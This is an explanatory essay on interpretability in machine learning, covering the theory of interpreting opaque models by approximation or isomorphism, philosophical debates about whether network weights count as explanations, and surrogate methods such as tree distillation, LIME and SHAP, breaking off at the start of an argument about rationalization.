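# Approximation and isomorphism as ways to make explanations of opaque models understandable

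## What does it mean to interpret one explanation by another?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who has the final weights can explain any single output by working through the arithmetic that produces it from the input. For a network of useful size, that explanation involves millions of multiplications, and nobody learns from it why the network classified one scan as suspicious and the next as normal.

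A standard method in interpretability, also called explainable AI, is to pair an explanation that is hard to understand with a second, more familiar one. The second explanation may approximate the first, giving nearly the same outputs by simpler means. Or it may be isomorphic to the first, with the same structure, part for part, in a form that people find easier to read. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) drew this distinction as part of a general theory of interpretation, with medical AI as its main example. Some criticisms of the theory are good, but its vocabulary is useful even to people who reject parts of it.

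### Networks, linear models and trees

Mathematically, a network is a function f(x). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and f(x) is another number or list, such as a probability for each diagnosis. The function consists of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

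Two such units are enough for a network that computes the absolute value of a number, |x|:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first unit has a weight of 1 on the input, the second has a weight of −1, and the output adds their results. For the input −3, the first unit gives ReLU(−3) = 0, the second gives ReLU(3) = 3, and the sum is 3. For the input 5, the units give 5 and 0, and the sum is 5. This is a short and complete explanation of the network's behaviour.

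A linear model is a simpler kind of model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, with no nonlinear step. The philosopher Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter in a 2026 collection, attributes much of the trouble with networks to this difference. In a linear system, one can consider the effect of each input separately, but in a nonlinear system, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others.

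A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to an output. A tree for |x| needs only one question, whether x is negative. It returns −x if so and x if not. Ordinary trees have a fixed value at the end of each branch, not a formula, so they would approximate |x| with a series of steps. Many people find linear models and small trees easier to follow than networks, though Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that critics see little justification for this belief.

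### An explanation that nobody can follow

Erasmus and colleagues divide an explanation into three parts: the explanandum (the thing to be explained), the explanans (the thing that explains it), and a process of explanation that connects them. In their first example, the explanandum is the movement of a steel bearing across a flat table. The explanans is a law (magnetic fields attract ferrous metals) together with a fact (someone has brought a magnet close), and the process is deduction. This is the deductive-nomological model of explanation, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. Erasmus and colleagues find the same three parts in explanations that show an event was probable on statistical grounds, explanations that trace causal processes and their interactions, and explanations that describe a mechanism through its parts and their activities.

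From here they argue for what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon less explainable. Suppose a law L and some observed facts O together entail the movement of the bearing. If we replace L with a long list of more detailed laws about friction, induced magnetic force and so on, which jointly entail L, the conclusion still follows by deduction. The longer version is therefore still a deductive explanation, though it may be much worse to read.

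The thesis sets a low bar, as its defenders recognize. On their view, adding the irrelevant remark that a pinch of salt was under a hex makes the explanation of why it dissolved worse, but it is still an explanation. It would no longer be one if "all salt dissolves" were replaced with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", since that contradicts the best available theory.

In one real case, researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built a system that sorts mammograms by breast density, because dense tissue is an independent risk factor for cancer. The system uses ResNet-18, a network with 17 convolution layers (a type common in image processing) followed by one fully connected layer. The researchers used 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, including 41,479 images for training and 8,977 for testing. In testing, the system agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four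 density categories and 87% of the time on whether tissue was dense or non-dense. In clinical use, the figures were 90% and 94%.

Erasmus and colleagues describe how to explain why a system put a certain image in the class "dense". The explanation lists the weights at every node, the connections at every stage, the architecture, and the numbers that encode the image, along with the rule that the system assigns an image to its most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction. A computer can check every line of this explanation, but a radiologist would learn nothing from reading it.

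Erasmus and colleagues describe what is missing by separating explanation from understanding. Drawing on recent philosophy of science, they claim that to understand a phenomenon, a person must have an explanation of it and also meet a further condition, which depends partly on who they are and what they already know. The philosopher Henk de Regt, for example, counts a theory as intelligible to a scientist who can recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. Anyone who reads the formula for |x| can see that its graph is a V, but nobody can do the same with the weights of ResNet-18. Complexity therefore undermines understanding but not explanation, so a person can explain something without understanding it.

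The first claim is open to dispute. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that understanding a whole subject matter, unlike understanding why something happened, may not require any explanation. The gap is much less controversial. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that researchers know a network's weights and architecture exactly and can intervene on any part of it, yet do not understand the system as a whole.

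### Interpretation as a relation between explanations

The central idea in Erasmus and colleagues' theory is that when people cannot follow an explanation, the explanation itself needs work. Interpreting it means obtaining another, more understandable explanation from it. The explanation to be interpreted is the interpretandum, E, and the one offered in its place is the interpretans, E′. A process of interpretation shows how E′ relates to E.

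An interpretation of E can be partial or total. A partial interpretation keeps some part of E, usually the explanandum. If the first explanation of why the system classed an image as dense fails, a radiologist still wants to know why it did, and asks for a different explanans. A partial interpretation can also keep both the explanandum and the explanans and find a shorter deduction, as when a mathematician replaces a computer-checked proof with one that a person can keep in mind. A total interpretation changes all three parts. Suppose that an explanation of the density classifier uses a variable v throughout, and an investigation of the set-up reveals that v stands for radiologically white tissue. Replacing v with that phrase changes the explanans, the deduction and the explanandum, which becomes a claim about white tissue.

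The other distinction is between local and global interpretations. An interpretation is local when E′ explains only a subset of what E explains, and global when it explains all of it. Newton's law of gravitation, along with the masses and distances of the planets, explains the attraction between every pair of planets. A version that fixes one of the two masses as the Earth's explains only the attractions that involve the Earth, so it is local relative to the original. In the two-unit network, the second unit always gives zero for positive inputs, so f(x) = x explains all the outputs in that range. This local explanation is simpler because it leaves out the second unit.

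In total interpretation, E and E′ explain different things, so it is unclear why understanding E′ should help anyone understand E. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Suppose a hospital trains a small decision tree to imitate the density network. The network's weights explain why the network classified an image as "dense", and the tree's branches explain why the tree did. These are facts about two different programs, so someone could understand the facts about the tree perfectly and know nothing of those about the network. If the tree is instead taken to explain the network's output, the explanandum stays fixed and the interpretation is only partial, but the explanans then refers to branches that the network does not have.

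Erasmus and colleagues allow someone to replace an explanation in terms of radiological whiteness with one in terms of tissue density if there is some justification for doing so. Even then, similarity between the two phenomena does not imply that understanding will carry over, and they recommend it only as a good place to start looking. They propose two relations between E and E′ that might work better.

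Approximation is a relation between outputs. To approximate a network's function f(x), researchers look for a more understandable function g(x) whose outputs are close to those of f on some measure, such as the squared difference (f(x) − g(x))² summed over the inputs. How close g can get depends on which inputs matter. If f(x) = |x| and x ranges from −1 to 1, the best straight line is the flat one, g(x) = 1/2, which has a total squared error of 1/6 and misses the V shape entirely. For positive inputs alone, the line g(x) = x has no error. This is why linear approximations of networks tend to be local, as in the method LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. For global approximation, researchers more often use trees, which they train on the network's own outputs, a process called distillation. In both cases the simpler model is a surrogate for the network, and researchers hope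 that a person who can follow the surrogate has learned something about what the network does.

E and E′ are isomorphic when each part of E corresponds to exactly one part of E′ and the relations among the parts are the same in both. For example, the two-unit network can be restated as a recipe in plain words: write down how far the number lies above zero and how far it lies below zero, using 0 where it does not, and add the two results. Each result matches a unit, and the addition matches the output. The recipe is no simpler than the network, but someone who has never met ReLU can follow it. Erasmus and colleagues observe that understanding does not automatically pass between isomorphic things, since a person may understand an English sentence but not its equivalent in another language. For the same reason, a person who is lost in one form may find another form with the same structure clear.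 They add that an approximation of arbitrary accuracy in a different kind of model already goes beyond approximation into isomorphism, but neither term's definition alone supports so strong a claim.

Neither relation comes with a test for whether E′ is easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues concede that nobody can judge whether an interpretation succeeds without first choosing a theory of which features make explanations understandable, and they leave that choice to others. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that existing definitions of interpretability provide no formal principles for deriving concrete modelling rules. The complaint seems to apply to a definition that relies on "more understandable" without saying what makes an explanation so.

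### Is the list of weights an explanation at all?

The framework assumes that there is an explanation to interpret. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that this holds on the models of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but notes that they left out an influential one, the unificationist model. On this model, which Philip Kitcher developed in the 1980s, explaining means deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. A pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them. A set of patterns explains better when it yields a wider range of conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has stricter instructions. Newtonian mechanics does well on all three criteria because a handful of laws covers planets, projectiles and tides, and only quantities such as masses, positions and velocities may go in the blanks.

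Prasetya then evaluates the density classifier. Its instructions are strict, since the blanks accept only numbers that encode pixels. But its conclusions concern only images of breast tissue, and its premises are a huge number of weights. (Joining all the weights into one premise would be gerrymandering.) The network therefore gives no unifying explanation of its outputs, partly because it is complex. On this model, complexity does count against explanation, and the indefeasibility thesis is false. Prasetya suggests asking in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are.

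Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, accept the new question and grant that describing a network's workings can make a body of theory less unified, sometimes adding nothing beyond the outputs of that one network. They argue that the description is still an explanation, because Kitcher's derivations are all deductive and a derivation from a less unifying set still explains, though it advances understanding less. They read unification as a way to grade whole theories, not single explanations. They also find some unification in machine learning itself. ResNet-18 can classify images into over 1,000 categories, and the single technique of approximating a network by a tree works on many networks.

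The second part of this reply does not answer Prasetya well. Different classifiers may share the ResNet-18 architecture, but they do not share weights, and the weights were the premises at issue. The first part depends on how one reads Kitcher. Prasetya's objection succeeds if a derivation must come from the best-unifying set to count as an explanation, but not if any set that unifies to some degree is enough. The two sides disagree about whether the derivation counts as an explanation. Both accept that the output follows from the weights and that the derivation is of little use to a reader, so the need for interpretation remains.

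Páez raises a stronger version of the same doubt, calling the claim that opaque models are explainable "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produces the output, known or unknown. If an explanation is a true text that someone can write down, as Erasmus and colleagues intend, he thinks the claim is false for two main reasons. First, Hempel required laws to be general, and a list of weights contains only particular facts about one artefact. Second, nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different settings would predict equally well.

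The point about verification holds for an outsider who can only query a company's model, but not for anyone who has the network's files. A researcher with the files can read off the actual weights, even if other weights would have predicted equally well, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat exact knowledge of the weights as the starting point of their field. The point about laws is stronger, though Páez remarks elsewhere in the chapter that a trained model admits infinitely many input-output pairs and in that respect resembles a law more than a single fact.

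Páez proposes that we stop arguing about explanation and aim for understanding, which he measures by whether a person can use the system successfully. His view is close to that of pragmatists about explanation, such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, who hold that context and audience are part of what makes something an explanation. On the strongest reading of this view, a list of weights that helps nobody understand the model is not yet an explanation. Recent work on AI often takes a similar view. *GFGE* (2026) describes explanations as both a process and a product, which the recipient's beliefs, expectations and background knowledge help to shape. Beisbart and Räz reach a related conclusion by looking at practice. They find the separation of explainability from interpretability "rather stipulative", since computer scientists who work on interpretability seem to be trying to understand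 a model rather than interpret an explanation they already have.

Erasmus and colleagues reply that pragmatists add conditions to the three-part structure of explanation without disputing it, so a pragmatist could adapt the theory of interpretation with some additions. That seems right. If the weights are only a description until someone grasps them, the surrogate tree or the plain-language recipe becomes the first explanation of the network instead of the second. It must still have some definite relation to what the weights describe, or it explains a different object.

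## How is a simpler approximation built, and how close can it get?

Researchers can approximate an opaque model, such as a neural network, without examining its weights. They run it on inputs of their choice and train a second model on the outputs. The same procedure works for a random forest, which combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees by vote or average, and for any other model that turns an input into an output. How closely the second model can match the first depends on the second model's size and on the inputs used to compare them.

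### Distilling a network into a tree

Distillation into a decision tree has four steps:

1. Collect a large set of inputs that resemble the ones the network handles in use.
2. Run the network on each input and record the output.
3. Fit a small tree to these pairs, as if the network's outputs were the true answers.
4. Run both models on fresh inputs that played no part in the fitting, and measure how well they agree.

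The first three steps take very little code. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, two lines of Python train a network, one records the labels it predicts, and two fit a tree of at most three levels to those labels. The inputs in this example are the network's training data. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) generate extra inputs by adding a little random noise to real ones. The opaque model can label any number of these, so the tree can learn from far more examples than the original data contained.

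The usual algorithms for step 3 work from the top down. At each node they try every feature and threshold, keep the split that makes the two resulting groups most uniform, and then repeat the process within each group. They never revise an earlier split. This greedy method can miss the best tree, but *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that finding the best tree is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Exact solvers have still improved, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that the solvers built for ordinary trees also produce optimal surrogates when the network's outputs replace the true labels.

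Researchers were extracting decision trees from neural networks by 1995, when Craven and Shavlik published the TREPAN algorithm. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) uses a more flexible kind of tree. An ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold at each node. Each node in a soft tree uses all the features x, with its own weights w and bias b, to compute the probability of taking the right-hand branch as σ(x·w + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class, and the tree's output comes from the leaf the input is most likely to reach. These probabilities are smooth functions of the tree's parameters, so training can adjust the whole tree at once, as it would a network.

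Frosst and Hinton trained their trees on a mixture of the correct labels and the network's predicted probabilities. A prediction of 80% for the digit 3 and 19% for the digit 8 contains more information than the label "3" because it also shows that the image resembles an 8. They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), on Connect 4 positions, where the task is to predict the game's outcome, and on capital letters described by numerical attributes.

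| Data set | Tree trained on the true labels | Tree trained with the network's outputs | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between tree and network on the digits, but only a sixth of it on the letters. Accuracy measures how often each model matches the true labels, not how often the two models agree. It still limits the fidelity possible on the digits, because a tree that is right on 96.76% of the test images and a network that is right on 99.21% must agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of them.

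The tree for digits is also harder to read than the word "tree" suggests. It has eight levels, and each node on the way down has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, so the explanation of a single classification contains more than 6,000 numbers. Viewing each node's weights as a picture helps. Frosst and Hinton proposed using the tree in place of the network. Its fidelity to the network then hardly matters, because the tree itself produces the output.

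### Approximating a single case: LIME and SHAP

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) considered it an open challenge to find global approximations that are both close and readable. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), therefore approximates the model only around one input.

Suppose a classifier has assigned a message to the class "atheism" and someone wants to know why. LIME first rewrites the message as a list of the words it contains, with a 1 for each word. It then makes several thousand variants by deleting words at random, which turns some of the ones into zeros, and runs the classifier on each variant. A variant z counts for more if it is near the original message x. Its weight is

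π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a measure of distance and σ determines how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g by making the following loss as small as possible:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the variant and z′ is the variant's list of ones and zeros. The loss is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, with the variants nearest to the original input weighted most. To keep the explanation short, LIME gives nonzero weights to at most K words. It selects these words with a statistical technique called the Lasso, then sets their weights by least squares. For images, LIME uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of words, and greys them out instead of deleting them.

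Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that correctly classified 94% of held-out messages about Christianity and atheism. For one message, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test data had the same quirk, so the high accuracy did not reveal it.

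"Why Should I Trust You?" describes two limits of LIME. LIME cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because no list of patches can express that a whole photograph is sepia-toned. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case in question, no linear model will fit it well. The user can at least detect this second problem from the linear model's loss on the sampled variants.

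SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, also explains one output by a linear model of present and absent features:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

LIME's inventors chose their weighting of the variants by judgement, while Lundberg and Lee started from properties that the numbers φ should have. The numbers must add up to the model's exact output for this case. An absent feature's number must be zero. And if the model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's number must not fall. The Shapley values, which come from a problem in game theory about dividing a payoff among players, are the only numbers that meet all three conditions.

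For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise, and that each symptom occurs independently in half of all patients. With no information about the patient, the average output is 1/4, which is φ₀. For a patient with both symptoms, learning about the fever first raises the average by 1/4, to 1/2, and learning about the cough then raises it by 1/2, to 1. In the opposite order, the cough adds 1/4 and the fever adds 1/2. SHAP averages over the two orders, so each symptom gets 3/8. Adding these to φ₀ gives the model's output, 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1.

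With many features there are too many orders to go through. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear fit like LIME's gives the same numbers if a variant that keeps s of the M features has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. For four features, the weight is 1/4 for variants that keep one feature, 1/8 for those that keep two, and 1/4 for those that keep three. In LIME, by contrast, a variant with almost everything deleted has the least weight, because it is furthest from the original.

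### Fidelity depends on the inputs

A surrogate's fidelity is a number that summarizes the gaps between f and g over some set of inputs. For numerical outputs, researchers often use the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − g(x))², or its square root, which has the same units as the output. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for instance, computes the root-mean-square error of a local surrogate over 50,000 artificial points within a fixed radius of the case. Another common measure is

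R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of f's outputs)

It is 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for one that does only as well as always giving f's average output, and negative for one that does worse.

For classifiers, the simplest measure is the share of inputs that get the same label from both models. This measure doesn't account for how confident the models are. With a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement, while 0.51 and 0.49 do not. It can also be misleadingly high. If a network labels 95% of scans as normal, a surrogate that labels every scan as normal agrees with it 95% of the time.

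All of these measures depend on the inputs as well as on the surrogate. Take the two-unit network f(x) = |x| and the surrogate g(x) = x. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the surrogate is exact and R² is 1. If 1% of the inputs come from the range between −1 and 0 instead, R² falls to 0.84, and if half do, it falls to −7, although neither model has changed. A hospital that measures a surrogate's fidelity on its own patients therefore learns little about the surrogate's fidelity on another hospital's patients.

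A stricter standard, functional equivalence, requires the same output for every possible input. Testing a finite sample cannot establish it, and it is hard to establish by any method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites Vidal and Schiffer's proof that deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a given ensemble of trees is NP-hard, although comparing two single trees is easy.

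Fidelity is also different from accuracy on the task. Eshbaugh (2025, *Faithful to What?*) fitted surrogates to networks that predict numerical outcomes and found that some high-fidelity surrogates lacked the networks' advantage over simpler models. Several predicted the real outcomes worse than linear models trained directly on the data. This is probably because R² averages over all the network's outputs. A surrogate with an R² of 0.95 misses only 5% of the variance in those outputs, but that 5% may include what made the network more accurate than simpler models.

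### Global and local approximations of |x|

One of the simplest possible networks computes |x|. Between −1 and 1, the best straight-line approximation to it is the constant 1/2. The line is flat because |x| rises equally in both directions from 0, so any tilt that improves the fit on one side worsens it on the other. If x is uniformly distributed, the line's mean squared error is 1/12 and its R² is exactly 0, meaning it captures none of the variation in the network's output.

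Around x = 0.5, the local line g(x) = x is exact as long as the sampled variants stay positive. If the neighbourhood is widened to run from −0.5 to 1.5, the slope of the best line drops to about 0.69, though the network and the case are the same.

The best-fitting line over any interval centred on x = 0, however small, has a slope of zero. Someone who reads the slope as the importance of x would conclude that x does not matter there, even though moving away from 0 in either direction raises the output.

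SHAP gives almost the opposite picture. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output, |x| − 1/2. At x = 0.5, the SHAP value is zero and the local line has a slope of 1. At x = 0, the SHAP value is −1/2 and the slope is zero. Both are correct, because the slope describes how the output would change if x changed slightly, while the SHAP value describes how the output differs from the average.

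Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that many such disagreements have the same source. They analysed eight popular methods and found that each one looks for the linear model g that minimizes an expected loss,

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where x₀ is the case to be explained, ξ is a random perturbation of it, and ℓ measures the gap between f and g at the perturbed point. The methods differ only in the perturbations they use and in whether they match the outputs of f or its gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input.

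| Method | How it perturbs the case | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | adds noise of vanishing size | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies the input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies the input by a factor close to 1 | gradients |
| LIME | switches features off, favouring variants near the case | outputs |
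| KernelSHAP | switches features off, with the Shapley weighting | outputs |
| Occlusion | singles out one feature at a time | outputs |

Han and colleagues add that when f takes continuous inputs, LIME is not a true approximation, because g takes only ones and zeros and so has a different domain.

They also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If d is the worst-case loss of the best available simple model over all inputs, then any explanation that fits f well in one neighbourhood has a loss of at least d in some other neighbourhood. For |x| and straight lines, with squared error as the loss, d is 1/4 because the best line is off by 1/2 at its worst points. The line g(x) = x is exact for all positive inputs, but its squared error at x = −1 is 4.

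The short proof picks any neighbourhood that includes an input where the explanation has a large error. The theorem is still useful to anyone looking for the best explanation method, because "best" has no meaning until someone has chosen a neighbourhood. Once they have, there is a best linear model for it. The theorem rules nothing out when d is zero, which means that f itself belongs to the class of simple models. Han and colleagues use this case as a test of explanation methods. If the opaque model is linear, a good method should recover it.

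*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single local explanation of a complex model supports no conclusion about the model's function unless the developer vouches that the function is simple or that the explanation stays the same nearby. For example, a function with a slope of 1 at x = 0.5 could bend at 0, at 0.49 or at both. This seems right when the explanation is only a slope. An explanation that also gives a radius and the error within it does rule out some functions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting similar information, namely how the neighbourhood was defined and the share of test cases for which the local fit is acceptable.

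Local surrogates also fit less well as networks get deeper. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured the fidelity (R²) of local surrogates on five data sets as the network was made more complex. Standard linear LIME lost fidelity most steeply. The fidelity of a version with ordinary trees levelled off or declined once the network had two or three layers. A version with neural decision trees, which combine neural networks and decision trees, kept much more of its fidelity.

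The explanation given there, that linear models are fundamentally incapable of approximating deep networks' decision boundaries, is too strong for ReLU networks. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, as |x| does, so a linear model can match it exactly around almost every input if the neighbourhood is small enough. Deeper networks can have many more pieces, and a neighbourhood of fixed size then covers more of them.

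### How large must the surrogate be?

A tree can follow |x| across the whole interval, which a straight line cannot. A tree with constant leaves divides the interval into segments and predicts the average of |x| on each. With an odd number of leaves, 2k − 1, the best arrangement has one segment from −1/k to 1/k and k − 1 segments of length 1/k on each side. Within every segment, |x| varies over a range of 1/k, so the mean squared error is 1/(12k²) and R² is 1 − 1/k².

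| Leaves | Root-mean-square error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.144 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.058 | 0.96 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.99 |
| 57 | 0.010 | 0.999 |

Halving the error takes about twice as many leaves. A tree with an R² of 0.99 has 19 leaves and is harder to read than the network it approximates. If each leaf can hold a linear function, two leaves are enough to reduce the error to zero.

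The choice between constant and linear leaves also matters on real data. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of approximating random forests in 11 simulations and on 67 benchmark data sets. For numerical outcomes, SLIM, which builds a tree with a small additive model in each leaf, was the best all-round method for matching the forest's predictions. For classification, inTrees, which extracts rules from the forest, was the best overall. A third method produced the most compact surrogates, and no method was best on every criterion. The researchers recommend judging prediction similarity together with the surrogate's size and whether it relies on the same variables as the forest.

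This conflict between size and accuracy can be written as a single objective. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, the researcher minimizes the surrogate's infidelity on a stated set of inputs plus λ times its complexity, which might be the number of rules or the depth of a tree. LIME's objective has the same form. The number λ is how much extra infidelity the researcher will accept to reduce complexity by one unit, and the mathematics does not determine its value.

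People sometimes cite universal approximation as a reason to expect good surrogates. A class of models has this property if, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any error greater than zero, some model in the class stays within that error of the function. The best-known theorems, from around 1989, concern networks with one hidden layer. Trees with constant leaves also have the property, because a continuous function hardly varies within a small enough box, and a tree can divide the region into boxes as small as necessary. A tree can therefore approximate any ReLU network on such a region to within any error greater than zero.

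The property does not limit the tree's size, provide a way to find the tree, or cover inputs outside the region. Size is the main problem when there are many inputs. Cutting each of ten inputs into 57 segments, as for |x|, gives 57¹⁰ boxes, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. Known bounds for networks also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) derives one for functions that polynomials approximate very efficiently, and the width it allows is still a quantity raised to the power 2d, where d is the number of inputs. If that quantity is 5, the factor is 25 for one input and about 95 trillion for ten. This is an upper bound, so a particular function may need far less.

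The right kind of surrogate can avoid exponential growth in size. The function |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₁₀| needs only 20 ReLU units. A single tree with linear leaves needs 1,024 leaves to match it, one for each combination of signs. But ten trees with two leaves each, whose outputs are added, also match it exactly and are easy to read.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a more general limit in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If an explanation g is simpler than the model f by more than a fixed constant, they must differ on at least one input. Otherwise, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g. The proof is sound, but one disagreement among billions of inputs may not matter, and a network with millions of weights can have low Kolmogorov complexity if a short program computes the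 same function.

### When a shallow tree is enough

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) asked when a classifier has an accurate approximation that is also small. Erasmus and colleagues left open what makes an explanation understandable. Bressan and colleagues settle this by definition, measuring complexity by the depth of a decision tree, which is the largest number of questions on any path.

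They consider a classifier c, which assigns 0 or 1 to every input, and a class H of simple yes-or-no tests that the tree may use. They call c approximable by H if, for every distribution of inputs and every positive error ε, some finite tree disagrees with c on at most a fraction ε of inputs. They call c interpretable by H if the depth the tree needs also has a bound that depends only on ε. This bound has to hold only when ε is small enough for the given distribution.

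One might expect a whole range of cases, with the depth growing slowly for some classifiers and quickly for others. Bressan and colleagues proved that there are only three possibilities, provided that H has a finite VC dimension. (This is the largest number of points that the tests can separate in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is three.) The possibilities are:

1. c is not approximable by H.
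2. c is approximable, but no function of ε bounds the depth.
3. A single constant bounds the depth for every distribution and every ε.

A disk in the plane illustrates all of them. Suppose c is 1 inside the disk and 0 outside. If the tests may use only the horizontal coordinate, no tree can distinguish two points on the same vertical line, so c is not approximable. If the tests may use any straight line, a polygon can approximate the disk as closely as one likes. But the polygon needs more sides as the distribution concentrates its inputs closer to the disk's edge, so no fixed number of sides is enough for every distribution. If no inputs fall in a thin ring around the disk, a polygon drawn around the disk within that ring makes no errors, and the number of sides it needs depends only on the ring's width.

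Surprisingly, if any bound on tree depth exists, then a constant one does too. The proof uses boosting, a technique for combining many weak classifiers into a strong one. Suppose that, for every distribution, some tree of depth d beats a coin toss by a fixed margin. Then there is a number r such that, for any finite sample, a majority vote of r of these trees classifies every point correctly. Attaching each tree to the leaves of the previous one combines them into a single tree of depth at most r × d, and neither r nor d depends on ε. If there is no such d, then for each depth there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth achieves the margin, and a mixture of these distributions rules out any proposed bound.

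The theorem is less encouraging for practice than it may sound, because a constant can be large. For classes H with an infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove a depth bound of (d / 2γ²) · log(1/(2ε)), where γ is the margin over a coin toss. With d = 3, γ = 0.1 and an error of 1%, that is 150 times the logarithm of 50, or several hundred levels. The theorem also covers only classifiers, not numerical functions like |x|. The classifier "is |x| greater than 1/2?" is an easy instance of the third possibility, since two questions about x suffice. Finally, the theorem concerns only whether a tree exists, and Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data or computation it would take to find one.

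### Different trees from the same model

Finding a good tree is difficult even for |x|. A greedy algorithm with constant leaves gains nothing by splitting at 0, because the average output is 1/2 on both sides. The best first splits, at about 0.618 and −0.618, are exactly tied, so the choice between them depends on chance imbalances in the sample, and all the later splits depend on that choice. SLIM avoids this difficulty because it fits a model on each side of every candidate split before choosing one. With a line on each side, the split at 0 removes all the error.

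Access to the network's internals might make the approximation faster to build. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses them to distil networks into trees in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods that rely on data or queries alone. The algorithm assumes that the network already represents the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear form, so the result doesn't apply to networks that have learned something unlike a tree.

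Zhou and colleagues measured how much distilled trees vary when researchers have only the original model's outputs. They trained a random forest on simulated data with a nearly tree-like pattern, which should have made distillation easy, and distilled the same forest 100 times into trees with five levels. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of labels, but their structure varied from run to run. It became identical across runs only when the algorithm could draw up to a million artificial inputs for each split. The extra inputs hardly changed the trees' agreement with the forest, so readers cannot tell from a high fidelity score whether a second run would give a different tree.

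They then applied the method to 836 people's answers to an 88-item questionnaire for severe depression. The distilled tree asks at most five questions and matches the forest's diagnosis about 90% of the time. With up to 500,000 artificial inputs per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree structure.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that how much this instability matters depends on how the tree is used. If a clinic screens patients with the five-question tree itself, the tree correctly explains each result, even if chance helped shape it. If the clinic keeps using the forest and offers the tree as an explanation of it, the tree's questions should be ones that another run would also find.

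## Can a model that works differently inside give understanding of the original?

A distilled tree can come out the same on every run and still have little in common with the forest it imitates. If a clinic uses the tree to tell a patient that two of her answers to the depression questionnaire explain her result, the explanation is true of the tree but may not be true of the forest, which produced the result.

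The same worry arises for every post-hoc explanation, meaning one built for a finished model without altering it. Such methods have multiplied since 2017, and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists doubts about their fidelity first among the criticisms of their foundations. Philosophers call this worry the rationalization objection, because a person who rationalizes gives a respectable reason for something they did for another reason.

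### The rationalization objection

As an argument, the objection runs as follows:

1. A surrogate reaches its outputs by a different procedure from the original model.
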